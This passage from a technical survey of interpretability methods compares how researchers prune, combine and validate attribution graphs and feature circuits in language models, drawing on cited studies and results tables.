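The comparison is slightly uneven because a CLT feature has a separate output for every later layer. In an 18-layer model, CLTs have eight or nine times as many output parameters. But when Ameisen and colleagues compared the two types using the same amount of training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others, so the extra parameters do not seem to explain the whole difference.

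### How much computation an input needs

Most of these results are averages or come from single prompts, but some inputs need larger graphs than others. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used about 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia and built subgraphs of 26 sizes for each passage.

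Their graphs have no learned features. An edge is what one attention head moves from one token to another, what an MLP adds, or what the residual stream carries forward. Each edge's score measures the size of its contribution relative to everything else that enters the same node. The algorithm starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that connects to the subgraph, until the subgraph reaches the chosen size. The researchers then set all other edges to zero, run the model, and compare its output probabilities with the original ones.

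The error falls steeply as the subgraph grows from 0.01% to 1% of the full graph's edges. About 0.1% is enough to recover the most likely next token. In a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, a 100-token input has about 5 million edges, so 0.1% is about 5,000. At 1%, the subgraph recovers 40 to 60% of the probability mass. Recovering more than 60% takes about ten times as many edges.

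Kervadec and colleagues compare inputs by the area under the curve of error against size. A larger area means the model needs more of its graph for that input. Inputs with a larger area in one model tended to have a larger area in the others, with an average correlation of 0.52. The area was also larger when the model was less certain of the next token, and when its top prediction was a rarer word. But the average correlation with uncertainty was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, so researchers could not use a model's uncertainty to predict how large a graph should be.

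The percentages should not be applied to feature graphs, which have different nodes and edges. The scores measure the size of a contribution, not its effect on the output. A better method might also find smaller subgraphs that work equally well. The variation between inputs is more likely to hold for feature graphs, because it is similar across many of the models.

### What to hold constant

If inputs need different amounts of computation, researchers comparing several graphs have to decide what should stay the same.

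A fixed node count keeps every graph readable but hides differences between prompts. A fixed share of influence lets the graph size vary, but the same share does not guarantee the same coverage, as the repeated concept shows. A fixed effect threshold is useful for checking whether a particular feature matters in several tasks, as long as the metric is the same, but it does not control the number of nodes or the coverage.

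The best way to compare the sizes of two circuits is to hold measured coverage constant and let the threshold vary. Marks and colleagues came close to doing this with the relative-clause circuits. Both have a faithfulness of 0.21, so it is fair to conclude that Gemma's circuit needs about 2.6 times as many nodes as Pythia's to explain the same share of the behavior. The two models' SAEs also differ, so the model may not be the only cause of the difference in size.

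Because of error nodes, some attribution graphs can't reach a fixed target for the replacement score, however many nodes they keep. In the five graphs from Birardi, the score before selection ranges from 0.63, for a prompt about the diaphragm, to 0.73, for one about the opposite of "small". The second graph could meet a target of 0.7, but the first could not. A fairer target would be a share of the unpruned graph's score. The selected features keep 71% of that score on the diaphragm prompt and 85% on the other.

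### The objection that every setting is arbitrary

None of this establishes how much coverage is enough, and both groups picked their thresholds by hand. The acronym prompt has a 27-node graph and a 236-node graph, and the method gives no reason to treat either as the correct one. A more serious problem is that researchers see the graph before they settle on a threshold, so they could stop at the size that gives the simplest explanation, just before a competing pathway appears.

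The most practical reply is to report the whole curve of coverage against size, as Marks and colleagues do for faithfulness and Ameisen and colleagues do for both graph scores. Readers can then see what the chosen graph leaves out and how much larger it would have to be to include it. The curve can also narrow the choice of size, since on the acronym prompt there is little reason to go beyond 137 nodes. Kervadec and colleagues use their curves to suggest 0.1% of the full graph as the smallest size for basic faithfulness, but only as a rule of thumb.

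With a curve, someone still has to choose arbitrarily which graph to label and interpret. Mistakes in the scores also affect the curve. If the ranking puts an important feature near the bottom, every graph except the largest will lack it, and the curve will not show which feature is missing.

Another response is to train sparsely connected transcoders, which need no edge threshold. Researchers still have to choose how strongly training penalizes connections, and a stronger penalty usually makes the features worse at reproducing the model. But they make this choice once, before seeing any prompt, so they cannot adjust it to make a particular graph look better.

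## Combining prompts and token positions

A circuit for subject-verb agreement should apply to many sentences, but researchers compute effects and influence on one sentence at a time. To get one graph for a whole task, they have to combine prompts, and the result depends on whether they do so before or after discarding low-scoring nodes. Marks and colleagues combine first, averaging each node's effect over all the examples and comparing the average with the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues build and prune a separate graph for each prompt, so anyone combining their graphs has to do so after pruning.

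### What averaging removes

Suppose a feature has an effect of +0.3 on half of the prompts and −0.3 on the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the average fails any fixed threshold, even though the feature would pass a threshold of 0.1 on each prompt separately. Effects can also cancel between paths within one prompt, but here the feature has a clear net effect on each prompt.

A feature that always promotes plural verbs would behave like this under zero ablation if half of the subjects were singular. The metric can also cause the cancellation. If it is always log P(have) − log P(has), a plural-noun feature raises it when the researcher patches from "girl" to "girls" and lowers it when patching the other way. Marks and colleagues avoid this by measuring the preference for the verb that fits the patch sentence, which gives the feature a positive effect in both directions.

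Averaging over prompts can also remove rare features. If a feature has an effect of 1 on one prompt in twenty and no effect on the others, its average effect is 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 removes it, even though it may rank first in the graph for the prompt where it acts. Averaging absolute values would stop positive and negative effects from cancelling, but the rare feature's average would still be 0.05.

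| Method, with a cut at 0.1 | Effect of +0.3 or −0.3 | Effect of 1 on one prompt in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the effects, then cut | Removed | Removed |
| Average the absolute effects, then cut | Kept | Removed |
| Cut each prompt, keep what passes at least once | Kept | Kept |
| Cut each prompt, keep what passes every time | Kept | Removed |

Leaving out the rare feature matters little if the circuit is meant to explain average performance, but it matters much more to someone investigating an unusual mistake.

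### When examples use different mechanisms

Averaging also assumes that the model handles all the examples in the same way. To test what happens when it does not, Rai, Geva and Yao (*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, 2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, then looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
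|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks because it contained parts of both mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. High faithfulness therefore does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

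Rai and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges. A fixed threshold could give a different result, because mixing two tasks equally halves the average effect of anything that matters to only one of them. A node with an effect of 0.15 on addition and none on the other task would average 0.075 and fall below a threshold of 0.1. A ranking is less sensitive to this, because mixing halves the task-specific effects for both tasks and so leaves their order relative to each other unchanged.

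Circuits can also differ between examples of the same task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as active and passive versions of a sentence, across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. One circuit in Qwen2.5-7B had a faithfulness of 0.93 for questions about the first object in a list, but only 0.27 for questions about the eighth.

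They solve this by scoring every example separately, grouping examples with similar scores, and averaging only within each group. If the prompts that use a rare feature end up in the same group, the feature's average effect in that group becomes large again. But a group can still contain more than one mechanism. Marks and colleagues clustered text automatically by the model's internal state, and one cluster seemed to be simply about continuing number sequences. Its circuit combined general features that increment many numbers and letters with narrow features that recognize a repeated pattern around a specific number, such as 3.

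### Adding up token positions

Averaging over prompts only makes sense if the nodes correspond across prompts. Marks and colleagues therefore keep token positions separate only in sentences built from a template. In other text, they sum a feature's effects over all positions before averaging over examples, so each feature appears once and the graph no longer shows at which positions it acts.

Summing over token positions can favor features with tiny effects at many positions. An effect of 0.01 at each of 50 tokens adds up to 0.5, which passes the threshold of 0.4 used for number sequences, while an effect of 0.3 at a single important token does not. Effects with opposite signs at different positions can also cancel.

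*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) measured both problems for edges between the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Allowing effects at different positions to cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when the same method was applied to different subsets of the data. Using the sum over positions instead of the largest single value changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between subsets. Sparse features are active at fewer positions than attention heads and MLPs, so these problems may be smaller in feature circuits.

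Haklay and colleagues keep positions separate without requiring texts to share a template or length. They divide each text into spans with the same roles, so "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They add up scores within each span and then average over examples. A language model can define and label the spans, and the resulting circuits are about as faithful as those based on human-designed spans.

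### Combining graphs after the cut

Researchers who prune a separate graph for each prompt can take the union of the graphs, which contains every node that survived at least once, or the intersection, which contains only nodes that survived every time. The union includes rare features, but it also accumulates irrelevant ones. If an irrelevant feature has a 1% chance of surviving on each prompt, independently of the others, it has an 18% chance of entering the union of 20 graphs. The intersection can lose features that usually survive. A feature with a 95% chance of surviving on each prompt, again independently, has only a 36% chance of surviving on all 20.

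Union and intersection can also misrepresent paths. If one graph has an edge from A to B and another has an edge from B to C, the union shows a path from A to C that may not exist on any prompt. If the path from A to C runs through B on half of the prompts and through D on the other half, the intersection keeps A and C but nothing between them.

Keeping only the features and edges that appear in most graphs is a compromise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends this for repeated runs of a circuit search, because individual runs keep different edges. Applied across prompts, it would still remove a feature that acts on only one prompt in twenty.

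*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a common core of features in graphs for 100 prompts. The graphs explain the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from a model's activations. The features that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. But a random feature may appear in almost none of the graphs, so even the core features could be missing from many of them, and there may be no feature that appears in every graph.

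Sometimes it makes more sense to group the graphs than to merge them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the task with Mary and John. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups according to the order of the names, a difference that a union of all the circuits would hide.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest using a family of related prompts to find the uninteresting features that their diagrams leave out. The features to remove would be those that appear on every prompt.

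Other prompts can also help to label a graph without changing which features are in it. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) started with a pruned graph of 1,182 features for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". One feature seemed to respond to the word "is" on that prompt. Across five related prompts, it was most active on several different words, including "is", "the" and "as", when they came just before "capital". The feature therefore seems to promote the word "capital", which would have been hard to tell from the original prompt alone.

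### Averaging effects or shares

Instead of combining pruned graphs, researchers could average influence over prompts before they cut. This gives different results from averaging effects, because influence is a share of each prompt's output:

| | Total effect on the metric | Feature's effect | Feature's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, feature X | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 2, feature Y | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

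If X acts only on the first prompt and Y only on the second, their average effects are 2 and 0.05, so a fixed threshold of 0.1 keeps X and removes Y. Their average shares are both 0.25, so they tie in an influence ranking.

Averaging effects identifies the features that account for most of the total effect across the dataset, but prompts with strong outputs dominate the average. Averaging shares identifies the features that matter on a typical prompt, but prompts with a very small total effect count as much as any other. Excluding those prompts would reduce the problem. Because influence is unsigned, a feature that helps on some prompts and hurts on others does not cancel out, though a rare feature still gets a low average.

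Influence shares can be compared between graphs only if they are shares of the same kind of quantity. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, compare a model's graphs before and after an edit that changes a fact, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They trace a single target token in each graph and give it a weight of 1, because the standard method would divide the weight among several likely tokens. A feature's influence is then its share of one logit in each graph, but it does not show how large that logit was.

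Ameisen and colleagues also average the raw strength of connections over a large body of text. If V_ij is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j through the residual stream, and a_i and a_j are their activations, the average contribution is

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\right]V_{ij}$$

The term **1**(a_j > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. This average has the same problem with rare features. If V_ij is 0.4 and the two features are active together on one token in a thousand, with the source at 3, the result is only 0.0012. A second version weights each token by the target's activation:

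$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

If the target is active nowhere else, this gives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, the full strength of the connection when it is in use. The formula ignores tokens where the target is inactive, so they no longer dilute the average, but it also misses a source that keeps the target inactive. Both versions also leave out connections through attention, so they cannot replace the full attribution graphs.

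### Merging positions before a share-based cut

*DifFRACT* merges token positions and then prunes by cumulative influence, so combining before pruning does not require a fixed threshold. Each graph explains one feature of an image generator on one prompt, at one denoising step. The image has 1,024 token positions and the text has 512, so the same feature can appear at many positions.

The researchers first trace back from the target with positions kept separate, using at most 1,000 backward passes. They then merge all copies of a feature into one node and sum the signed weights of its edges. They also merge the error nodes within each layer and stream, and the input nodes within each stream. Finally, they keep 80% of the node influence and 98% of the edge scores, separately for image and text. The table gives the median sizes for 51 image features and 35 text features.

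| Stage | Image: nodes | Image: edges | Text: nodes | Text: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate positions | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 |
| After merging | 900 | 272,805 | 1,010 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 16,297 | 493 | 61,240 |

Merging removes most of the nodes, mainly by combining error nodes and input nodes rather than features. Pruning removes more of the edges than merging does.

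These graphs lose little of the target's value. The contributions in an image feature's graph differed from the correct total by 7.9% on average before pruning and 12.4% after. For text features, the error rose from 5.1% to 9.1%. Merging preserves the sum, so it doesn't add to this error, but this also means that the error can't be used to detect contributions that cancel between positions.

Such cancellation affects the influence scores. Suppose one feature contributes +5 to the target at one position and −4 at another, while a different feature contributes +2. With separate positions, the first feature accounts for 9 of the 11 units of total absolute input, or 82%. After merging, its net contribution is 1 and its share falls to 33%. Taking absolute values normally keeps opposing contributions from cancelling, but here it happens after the positions have been merged.

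The researchers merge only after tracing, so a source whose contributions cancel can at least enter the graph. They also store a map of where each feature is active. The map shows, for example, that features for "left" are active on the phrase "red house on the left", but it does not show where a feature helps or hurts the target.

*DifFRACT* compares steps of image generation by pruning graphs separately and averaging a summary of each, instead of merging prompts. It used 80 graphs, covering 20 targets at four steps. The average share of attribution from text fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last, with a decrease for all 20 targets. Averaging a summary avoids matching nodes between prompts, but it cannot identify features the prompts share.

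### What overlap between circuits means

The Pythia agreement circuits for relative clauses and for prepositional phrases share over 85% of their features, and both use the same thresholds. Each shared feature therefore has an average effect above the same minimum in both circuits, which cumulative-influence pruning would not guarantee.

A shared threshold still turns a gradual difference into a yes-or-no one. With a threshold of 0.1, a feature with effects of 0.11 and 0.09 on the two tasks counts as a difference between the circuits, while one with effects of 0.11 and 0.9 counts as shared. Comparing the scores directly would show that the first feature's effects are more similar. The circuits can also differ in size under a shared threshold. If one has 50 features and the other has 100, they can share at most half of the larger circuit.

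The measured overlap also depends on the metric. Rai and colleagues use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared edges by the number found in either circuit. Two circuits of equal size that share 85% of their edges have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.74.

Even a carefully measured overlap is weak evidence about mechanisms. In the comparison of task variants, the median Jaccard similarity was 0.54 when both circuits worked on each other's examples, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared 75 circuits for copying an earlier token, some using common tokens and others rare ones. The circuits had different edges, but in models larger than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

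A better test of whether the two agreement circuits work the same way would be to run each one on the other's sentences and measure its faithfulness there.

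## Whether the scores find the features that matter

Neither a fixed threshold nor cumulative-influence pruning can correct a bad score. If the ranking is wrong, a different threshold only gives a larger or smaller version of the wrong graph. Researchers test the scores by ablating features, one at a time or in sets, and checking whether the model changes as the scores predict.

### Gradient estimates against exact effects

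Marks and colleagues compared their gradient estimates with exact indirect effects for SAE features and errors in 30 relative-clause sentences. Attribution patching was accurate in most of Pythia-70M, but its estimates were sometimes too small in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients came much closer to the exact effects there. A single gradient probably predicts the effect of a change in an early layer less well because the change passes through more nonlinear steps before reaching the output.

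Underestimating a feature's effect can remove it under a fixed threshold but not under a cumulative cut. For example, a fixed threshold of 0.1 removes a feature whose true effect is 0.15 if its estimated effect is 0.08. A cumulative cut has no minimum score, so the feature ranks lower but may still stay in the graph. An error that shrank every score by the same proportion would not change a cumulative graph, but the errors here are mostly in early layers. They would raise the later layers' share of the total and could push early features out of a cumulative graph too.

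This check only covered nodes. The edge formula still uses slopes at the original sentence, so edges leaving the early layers may score too low even when the node scores are right.

A rough estimate can still be useful if it ranks the nodes or edges correctly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a test in which a model completes the documentation of a Python function. Gradient scores for edges explained only about 27% of the variation in the exact scores. But they recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, because the ranking mattered more than the size of the scores.

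A rule that keeps a fixed number of edges uses only the order of their scores, so errors in the scores' size don't affect it unless they change the order. A fixed threshold requires each score to be about the right size. A cumulative threshold requires the scores to be right relative to each other, because their relative sizes determine how many edges are kept.

Recovering a known circuit is a limited test, because people found that circuit by hand and may have missed parts of it. A reader commenting on *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* raised a similar objection, and added that ACDC ranked ahead of attribution patching on another benchmark, InterpBench. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tests circuits by their faithfulness instead, and found that integrated gradients produced more faithful edge circuits than plain attribution patching.

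### Influence against ablation

Influence is a share of paths in a graph, so it can't be compared with an exact effect. Ameisen and colleagues instead tested whether it predicts how much ablating a feature changes the model's output. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in turn and measured the change with KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

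They then correlated the logarithm of this change with the logarithms of three scores: the feature's influence, the weight of its direct edge to the logit, and its activation. Influence predicted the change best and activation predicted it worst, so counting indirect paths improves the ranking. However, a correlation over all features also rises when a score separates strong features from the many very weak ones, which is easy, so it does not show how well influence orders the features close to the cutoff.

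In a second test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated one feature and measured the relative change in a later one. The rank correlation between influence and this change was 0.72. In the examples they plotted, few pairs of features had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

Part of this agreement may come from how they ablate a feature. They calculate what the MLP outputs would be without it and hold them at those values for a few layers, which blocks some of the model's reactions to the ablation. They also point out that with frozen attention, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the edge is linear. The harder test is whether the effect continues to a third feature and on to the output.

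The graph is least reliable over long chains. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the original model and in the version that the graph describes, then compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew with each further layer, and errors in the size of the change grew much faster than errors in its direction. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization factors are responsible. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstruct the MLPs better.

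Cumulative pruning is vulnerable to this problem because every node on a long path adds to the total influence. The effects of the paths that take up the largest share of the 80% are therefore the hardest to confirm.

The scores can also become less accurate as inputs get longer. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared the estimated effects of the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph with the changes that interventions produced. The two agreed well across 300 conversations, but the agreement fell as the conversations grew from two turns to six. Longer texts allow more of the interactions that a linear estimate leaves out.

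### Features that act through attention

Some features matter because they change where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed, so their influence scores leave out this effect. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has hardly any influence. The researchers suspect that it mainly directs attention to the other words.

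In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to pick the year World War II ended from three options. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active after the correct option, but it does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Interventions showed that three "correct answer" features were crucial, and the researchers think these act by directing attention.

The gradients that Marks and colleagues use pass through the attention patterns, so their scores can include features that act by changing attention. The estimates may still be poor when attention is already close to 0 or 100%, because the gradient is then nearly zero.

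### Keeping a fixed number of features

Chen and colleagues measured how well the features that PIE keeps reproduce the output, rather than checking scores one by one. They fixed the number of features because they used a language model to describe each one. Describing 100 features costs about $2.35, while describing all 4,188 features active on an average prompt in Llama-3.2-1B would cost $98.

The score for feature f at token t is

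$$S(f,t)=\sum_s\left(\Delta a_f(t)\,W_f^{(s)}\right)^{T}\nabla_{h_s(t)}\mathcal{L}$$

Δa is the difference in the feature's activation between a clean and a corrupted prompt. W is what each unit of the feature's activation adds at location s, and the last factor is how fast the metric changes with the activation at s. Suppose the feature's activation differs by 2 between the prompts, and each unit raises the metric by 0.05 through one layer and 0.03 through another. The score is then 2 × (0.05 + 0.03) = 0.16.

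Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B on 2,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John, and on completing Python documentation. They compared their gradient score with activation size, the exact effect of patching one feature at a time, and RelP, which makes nonlinear operations linear during the backward pass. The table gives the average KL divergence from the original model on the name task, so lower is better.

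| Ranking | Llama: 50 | Llama: 100 | Llama: 200 | Gemma: 50 | Gemma: 100 | Gemma: 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Gradient score, rescored near the cutoff | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| RelP | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| One feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Activation | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.18 |

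Faithfulness separates the gradient score from RelP more clearly. With 50 features in Llama, faithfulness was 0.27 for the gradient score and 0.15 for RelP. The paper's text gives 0.30 for the gradient score, but its table lists that figure for the rescored version. The gradient score's faithfulness rose to 0.34 with 100 features and 0.43 with 200 in Llama, and to 0.39 and 0.55 in Gemma. So even with one of the best rankings, 100 features reproduced well under half of the behavior. The Gemma results varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of about 0.4 to 0.5.

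It took about 4,000 randomly chosen active features, nearly all of the active features in Llama, to match the 100 with the highest gradient scores.

The better scoring methods give more similar results as the number of features grows. With 800 features in Llama, both versions of the gradient score and RelP had a KL divergence of 0.22, because a set that large contains most of the important features whichever of these scores ranks them. Ranking by activation still had a KL divergence of 0.87. The choice between good scores therefore matters most for graphs small enough to label by hand, such as the 86-node agreement circuit in Pythia.

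Features near the top of the ranking also seem easier to understand. Chen and colleagues had one language model describe each feature and another write new text to fit the description, then checked whether that text activated the feature. On the documentation task in Llama, the gradient-ranked features scored an average of 0.73 with 50 features per prompt and 0.63 with 100. Marks and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked people to rate features for interpretability from 0 to 100. The 30 SAE features with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause averaged 62.3, compared with 52.8 for random SAE features. The raters were machine learning researchers, so other people might find the features harder to interpret.

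### Why exact effects gave a poor ranking

Patching one feature at a time measures each feature's effect exactly, but in the table the resulting ranking hardly improves after 50 features. On an average prompt, only 255 of about 4,200 active features in Llama and 185 of about 5,200 in Gemma had any effect on their own. The rest tied at zero, so beyond roughly 200 features the method was choosing at random.

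Chen and colleagues attribute the zeros to redundancy, because other features can make up for the missing one. Redundancy would normally make an effect small rather than exactly zero, so rounding may account for some of the ties. These features still had small but different gradient scores, which were enough to rank them usefully.

This limits what we can conclude from the accuracy check by Marks and colleagues. They judged gradient estimates by how closely they matched exact effects, but ranking by a perfectly matched estimate could still give a poor set of features. The problem is mainly with the weaker features. With 50 features, the exact ranking did slightly better than the gradient score in both models.

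For the rescoring near the cutoff, Chen and colleagues pair each borderline feature with eight that have safely made the cut and calculate the synergy of each pair:

$$\mathrm{Syn}(b,c)=\mathcal{M}(\{b,c\})-\mathcal{M}(\{b\})-\mathcal{M}(\{c\})$$

M is how much of the metric a set of features restores. If b and c restore 0.1 each on their own but 0.35 together, their synergy is 0.15. The borderline feature gets a bonus based on the median synergy over the eight pairs. A negative median counts as zero, so a feature isn't penalized for overlapping with others.

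One feature saved in this way responds to words that start with "J". It had just missed the cutoff in Llama but had a synergy of 0.156 with a later feature for given names. Its synergy with a feature for the name "Jacob" was −0.375, which suggests that the two features carry much the same information.

With 50 features, rescoring lowered the KL divergence by 0.11 in Llama and 0.09 in Gemma. Over 2,000 prompts, differences of that size are unlikely to be due to chance. The gains were smaller on the documentation task, at 0.04 in Llama and 0.01 in Gemma. The method tests only pairs that include a feature already in the set, so it can miss two weak features that matter only together.

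Rescoring could be added to either threshold, since both need a ranking. It would fit most easily with Marks and colleagues' scores, which already measure effects on a metric.

### Features that switch on after an intervention

An attribution graph includes only active features, so its predictions assume that an intervention does not switch other features on. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested this assumption on TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features with the highest encoder scores and set the rest to zero. Most of the SAEs tested keep 16 of 32,768 features.

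Suppose a TopK SAE keeps two features, and the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. An ablation in the previous layer lowers the second score by 0.2. The second feature's score is now 2.8, below the third's, so its activation drops from 3 to 0 and the third feature's activation rises from 0 to 2.9. The usual graph predicts that the second activation will fall to 2.8 and the third will stay at 0.

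Li measured five pairs of TopK SAEs in neighboring layers of small Pythia models. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the next SAE selected in 74 to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in activations. Reducing a feature by 10% instead changed the selection in 19 to 25% of cases.

Li's margin graph predicts the new score of every feature, including the inactive ones, and then reselects the features with the highest scores. The prediction error is the distance between the predicted and true changes, divided by the size of the true change, so predicting no change gives an error of 1. On one pair of SAEs in Pythia-70M, reselecting the features reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121.

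This did not improve predictions of the model's output. Li put the predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured the change in its preference for the correct verb form. The margin graph's average error was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

The reason is that the SAE's error changes too. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction can jump even though the model's activation barely changes. In the full calculation, the error changes in the opposite direction and cancels most of the jump. Li's test held the error at its old value, so the jump reached the output. The test used one task and one pair of SAEs, and a version that also predicted the change in the error might do better.

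On TopK SAEs, a graph built only from active features is a poor guide to which features will respond to an intervention. Rerunning the model is more reliable, and on a GPU it was also 3.5 times as fast as the margin graph. But these results give no reason to add inactive features to a graph to explain the output, because much of the switching changes how the SAE represents almost the same activation.

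A TopK SAE also drops features before anyone applies a threshold. A feature that narrowly misses the TopK selection gets no score, so neither pruning rule can keep it. Li compared SAEs trained from different random starts and found that much of the mismatch between their graphs came from features that one SAE had selected and the other had left just below its cutoff.

Other types of SAE have less of a problem. The usual graph had an error of only 0.075 with a ReLU SAE, where a feature's activation grows smoothly from zero. Marks and colleagues used this type in Pythia. The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, where each feature has its own threshold and its activation jumps from zero when its score passes that threshold. One JumpReLU feature cannot directly displace another, but sudden jumps are still possible, and Li did not test this type.

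### Training a mask to choose the set

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* uses a learned mask with a switch for every feature. Training adjusts each switch until it is fully on or off, and penalizes every feature left on. The researchers placed four SAEs in the residual stream, about ten layers apart, and used no error nodes. One of the resulting circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

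The researchers suspect that masks need fewer features than thresholded integrated gradients because thresholding keeps stranded features. Rescoring the features inside the pruned circuit would test this, because a stranded feature should have almost no effect there. They also propose removing only the weakest features, rescoring the rest, and repeating. This procedure would work with either a cumulative or a fixed cut.

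Training rewards any set of features that gives the right output, so a mask could select features that work in isolation but that the full model does not rely on. To check this, the researchers ablated five random groups of 14 nodes from a 55-node agreement circuit, both in the circuit and in the full model. Performance mostly fell by similar amounts in both.

Better evidence comes from a prediction about a new input. In the Python dictionary task, looking up a name gives an error if the name is not one of the keys. The circuit depended on features that detect repeated words, so the researchers expected the model to miss the error if the name appeared in the dictionary as a value instead of a key. The model did miss it, giving 8% probability to the start of the correct error message and 66% to a number. A circuit made of irrelevant features would probably not have led to such a specific prediction.

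A reader of the report compared the masking method to lasso regression, which tends to keep one of a group of related variables and drop the others. A feature missing from the mask may therefore matter as much as one in it. Another reader noted that a similar method had no advantage over attribution patching in earlier work on attention heads and MLPs, so the benefit may be specific to SAE features.

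### Changing only the selection step

Another way to improve on a simple cutoff is to keep the scores and assemble the circuit more carefully. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) did this in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, using integrated gradients to score edges between attention heads and MLPs. The standard method starts at the output and works backward, adding the highest-scoring edges that connect to the circuit built so far.

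They tried three changes:

- An optimizer finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score.
- A fixed portion of the circuit goes to edges with positive scores, and the rest to the largest scores of either sign.
- A filter removes edges whose scores are unreliable when the researchers resample the data.

The second change, reserving places for positive edges, is relevant to the thresholds of Marks and colleagues, which ignore the sign of an effect. Nikankin and colleagues found that ranking by absolute value can select too many edges that work against the correct answer. On validation data for GPT-2's name task, reserving places nearly halved the gap between the circuit's performance and the full model's. But the best proportion of reserved places differed between tasks, so they had to tune it for each one.

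They then tested two combinations on new data from six pairs of models and tasks. One was meant to match the full model as closely as possible, and the other to get the highest performance from the circuit. Each beat the standard method in four of the six cases, mostly by small amounts.

The optimizer found sets of features with much higher total scores than the standard method did, but these sets were hardly more faithful. This suggests that the scores themselves are the main limit, and more careful thresholds would probably be limited in the same way.

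*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes an alternative by Brunello and colleagues that scores whole paths from the input to the output. Keeping a path keeps every node on it, so pruning this way cannot leave a remaining feature disconnected from the input or output. The drawback is that a graph usually has far more paths than edges.

### When ablation is a poor judge

Most of these comparisons keep a small set of features or edges and ablate everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that this test can fail for reasons unrelated to the circuit. Across four models and several thresholds, running only the pruned graph preserved the model's prediction between 0 and 77% of the time. In three of the models, keeping more of the graph did not consistently raise this rate. In Llama-3.2-1B, the rates at four thresholds were 12, 12, 0 and 38%.

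The paper's explanation is that ablating most of a model puts it in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. How unusual that state is depends on which parts remain, not only on whether the right ones do. Removing the important nodes instead of keeping them has a similar problem. On 11 to 28% of predictions, removing the top nodes changed the answer, but removing more could change it back.

Averages over many prompts are less erratic than a yes-or-no test on one prediction. The PIE results, for example, improve steadily as more features are added by gradient score. But a small difference in faithfulness between two circuits on a single prompt may be due more to the ablation than to the choice of features.

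### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare a fixed effect threshold with a cumulative one on the same scores. Chen and colleagues compare scores at a constant number of features. The Gemma study compares a threshold with a trained mask, and Nikankin and colleagues compare ways of building a connected circuit.

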